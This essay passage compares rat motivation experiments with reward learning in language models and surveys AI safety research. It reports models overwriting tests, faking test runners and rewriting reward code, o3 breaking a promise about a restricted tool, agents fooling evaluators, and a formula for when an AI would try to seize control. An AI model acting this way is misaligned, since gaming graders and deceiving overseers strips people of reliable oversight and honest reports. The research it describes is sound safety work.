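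None of the rat experiments tests a natural need that the rats' ancestors had never faced. The nearest case is the experiment in which laser stimulation of the amygdala led rats to seek out painful shocks. The stimulation put their brains into a state that evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for. Because the laser acted directly on the circuits that produce motivation, the experiment was not a fair test of how an inherited rule extends to an unfamiliar need, but it does show that such circuits can fail badly outside their normal range.

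The experiment would be a better precedent for AI if the rats had learned the value of salt from mild shortages and slightly salty food, because a learned value would then have extended from ordinary cases to an extreme one. However, the evidence for this explanation is weak.

### Whether an evaluator still runs after training

A rat's innate circuits evaluate outcomes throughout its life. In reinforcement learning, a language model's answers are scored by a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once in use, the model normally answers without a grader, relying on what it learned in training and what it reads in the conversation.

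If a user who has asked for recipes mentions having kidney disease, a model can immediately suggest less salt, because it has learned how such facts affect advice. In this way it differs from a rat with only a cached value. The conversation acts as the need signal, but the model learned its rule for using that signal, so it is closer to Shuvaev and colleagues' network than to a rat's innate salt circuit.

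Other arrangements keep something like an evaluator in operation:

| System | What evaluates outcomes during use | When it can respond correctly to a new need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | no separate evaluator | at once, if what it learned in training covers the case |
| Language model with a reward model that ranks its answers | the reward model | at once, if the reward model judges the case correctly |
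| Agent that goes on learning from rewards | the source of its rewards | after experiencing the outcome |
| Planner that can apply its reward rule to imagined outcomes | the reward rule | at once, if the rule covers the case |

To act correctly the first time, the agent therefore needs an evaluator that not only stays on but also judges outcomes before they happen.

A reward model can do this, but it chooses only among the answers the language model has written. If none of them takes the user's kidney disease into account, neither will the answer it chooses. The reward model also learned from examples and may misjudge a case unlike any of them. Using one therefore partly moves the problem of untried situations from the language model to the reward model.

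### Models trained to exploit their graders

Comparisons with rats can suggest what might go wrong, but experiments on AI systems are better evidence of how trained rewards generalise. In 2022 researchers described an agent trained on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that became progressively easier to cheat on, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward code. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats this as weak positive evidence, because the models did it in fewer than 1% of new cases and the training was artificial.

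Rewriting the reward code is an extreme form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with flawed grading, without telling the models about the flaws. The models found many of them and learned to overwrite tests, copy the expected answers from a file, and replace the test runner with a program that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting a flaw.

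Cheating also increased on tasks outside the training set, including a game of chess against a strong program, but the increase was uneven. In a maze task, a model rarely looked for the file that contained the reward function, but it exploited the file the few times it found it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive to maximise reward.

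The training had almost no effect on other kinds of misconduct. The models scored about zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting monitoring, as it had before training. Telling a model during training that it must never cheat, while still rewarding it for cheating, made no difference. Both models are capable of becoming broadly misaligned, since training them to imitate bad examples can cause it. But nearly all the training tasks involved software, and the researchers acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have had wider effects.

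Other studies report mixed results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained to exploit graders also scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. However, one of them, a version of GPT-4o, showed more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports broader misalignment in only some cases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained with flawed graders can learn a reusable way to exploit the reward. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, that reuse was strongest on tasks similar to the training tasks.

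### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues come closer to a revaluation experiment. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The two usually coincide in training, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the model follows. The researchers therefore used invented articles, memos and transcripts to change a trained model's beliefs about the grader.

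Telling a model only about the grader's preference did not work. A model that learned that the grader favoured one style of code might infer that users favoured it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers solved this by giving the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy, and calculated

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

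A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials.

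| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's dishonesty therefore changed with what the model believed about the grader, although the model had received no reward for acting on the new belief. Most of the change was towards honesty, since the later version had broken the promise nearly as often before it learned from any documents as its more dishonest copy did afterwards. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents drew attention to honesty in general. This might explain why the early version broke its promise much less often after either set, but not the gap between the two copies.

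This experiment changed what the model had to do to earn a high score, whereas the rat experiments changed how much the reward was worth to the rat. The equivalent for a rat would be learning that sugar water now came from the chain instead of the lever. The results show that a trained model can use new information about rewards, but they don't show what would happen if the reward lost its value.

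*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, includes two reward-hacking models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research trained from GPT-OSS and Kimi. These were apparently Yudelson and Ivanov's models. In a test of coding style, reward-hacking training raised GPT-OSS's average grader gap from 33 to 86 points but changed Kimi's far less.

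A gap of 86 points seems hard to explain as just a collection of tricks. But a model can switch coding style without searching, whereas finding the reward file in a maze takes persistence. GPT-OSS may readily do what it thinks a grader wants but make little effort to find out how an unfamiliar task is graded.

A model that follows its grader might behave unpredictably when there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that its behaviour would then no longer be tied to what its developers intended. Yudelson and Ivanov saw almost no undesired behaviour in tests where a model could not guess what would be rewarded, which is somewhat reassuring. But their models had learned to cheat mainly on software tasks, and a model with a broader drive for reward might act differently.

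### Keeping an evaluator in charge

Byrnes's 2020 design would keep an evaluator running while the system is in use. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares a planning agent of this kind to an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates them. The agent acts on its desires and generally does not try to maximise the reward signal. The design is attractive because the evaluator could change what the agent wants as soon as circumstances changed, before the agent made a serious mistake.

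The evaluator would need a reliable source of correct answers to learn from. Salt is an easy case because the tongue has receptors for it. Byrnes acknowledged in the comments that other cases are harder. To learn what makes a person attractive, for example, the brain first has to work out whether such a person is present. An AI system has no receptor for honesty or for harm to a user, so developers would have to build a detector, and the evaluator would learn the detector's mistakes.

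The agent might also learn to fool the evaluator. Byrnes gives the example of trying to salivate by vividly imagining a salty cracker, which works a little. Each time no cracker follows, the system that controls salivation can learn not to respond, but he warns that the planning system could still succeed in fooling it. In an AI system, reward for particular internal activity could teach the agent to produce that activity without the intended plan.

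The thirst experiments also raise the problem of how many steps separate an action from its outcome. If predictions fade over several steps, an evaluator might respond well to an immediate danger but not to the same danger at the end of a long plan. Artificial systems need not have this weakness, since successor features can carry a new value back to earlier actions. But developers would have to test the evaluator on long plans as well as immediate outcomes.

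### Giving reward-seeking a harmless target

Other proposals accept that training may produce some desire for reward and try to make that desire safe. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that, before reinforcement learning, developers give the model a limited desire to score well on its current task. If the model then cheated during training, training might strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for long-term power. The name refers to the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

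Under the proposal, developers would tell the model during use that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does. It would then have nothing to gain by cheating, and its other motivations could guide it. The proposal compares this to hunger, which stops driving behaviour once a person has eaten.

The plan relies on the model having useful motivations left over. Redwood Research acknowledges that the desire for score could displace them during training, since that desire alone would earn full reward. Making score-seeking acceptable could also increase cheating, and a model that learned its skills by pursuing a score might not work as hard without one.

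Satiation also works only if the model cheats because it wants the score. Redwood Research warns that some cheating may be reflexive, such as always using a certain command to end a test early. The animal experiments are another reason for caution, because full rats often kept working for a food until they had eaten it while full, and sometimes even after that. Promising or giving a model the score may therefore not change what it does the first time.

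*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports that the method can reduce cheating after training, even when reinforcement learning has rewarded cheating. But without a warm start, a preparatory stage of training, the models cheated as much in the test as they had in training. This loosely resembles the rats' need to experience an outcome in the new state, although a warm start could help for many other reasons.

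### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* extends the idea to unintended preferences that a model already has. Developers would try to identify those preferences and satisfy them when doing so takes few resources, as long as they do not catch the model undermining their control. The essay compares an unsatisfied model to a hungry dog, which may obey a trainer who controls its food but is less helpful when the trainer cannot see it or when food has spilled nearby. Developers would face a similar problem if they asked AI to do safety research that they could not check.

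The essay gives a rough condition for cooperation. An AI whose preferences are all cheap to satisfy should not try to seize control if

chance of success < 0.99 × its confidence that developers will keep their promise

The 0.99 is how fully the promise would satisfy the AI. If the AI is 90% confident in the developers, it should cooperate unless it thinks its chance of success is at least 89%. If it has less confidence in them, the threshold falls.

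The condition fails if the AI also has ambitions that developers cannot easily satisfy. Suppose an AI is motivated 90% by reward and 10% by long-term power. Satisfying its desire for reward would leave the desire for power to drive its behavior. If the other 10% were a desire to be helpful, satisfying the desire for reward would make the AI safer. Developers would therefore need to know what else the AI wants, and asking it may not be enough. When the essay's author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

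A revaluation experiment could test whether satiation works as these proposals assume. Researchers could first give half the copies of a model some ordinary tasks with a guaranteed full score, and give the other half the same tasks with normal grading. They would then train all the copies on separate tasks that they could cheat on. Finally, they would guarantee every copy a full score on similar new tasks and give no feedback. If all the copies stopped cheating, the promise alone would be enough to satiate them. If only those with earlier experience of a guaranteed score stopped, satiation would depend on something like incentive learning. If none stopped, the cheating would probably be a habit, or the models might not treat the promise as reliable.
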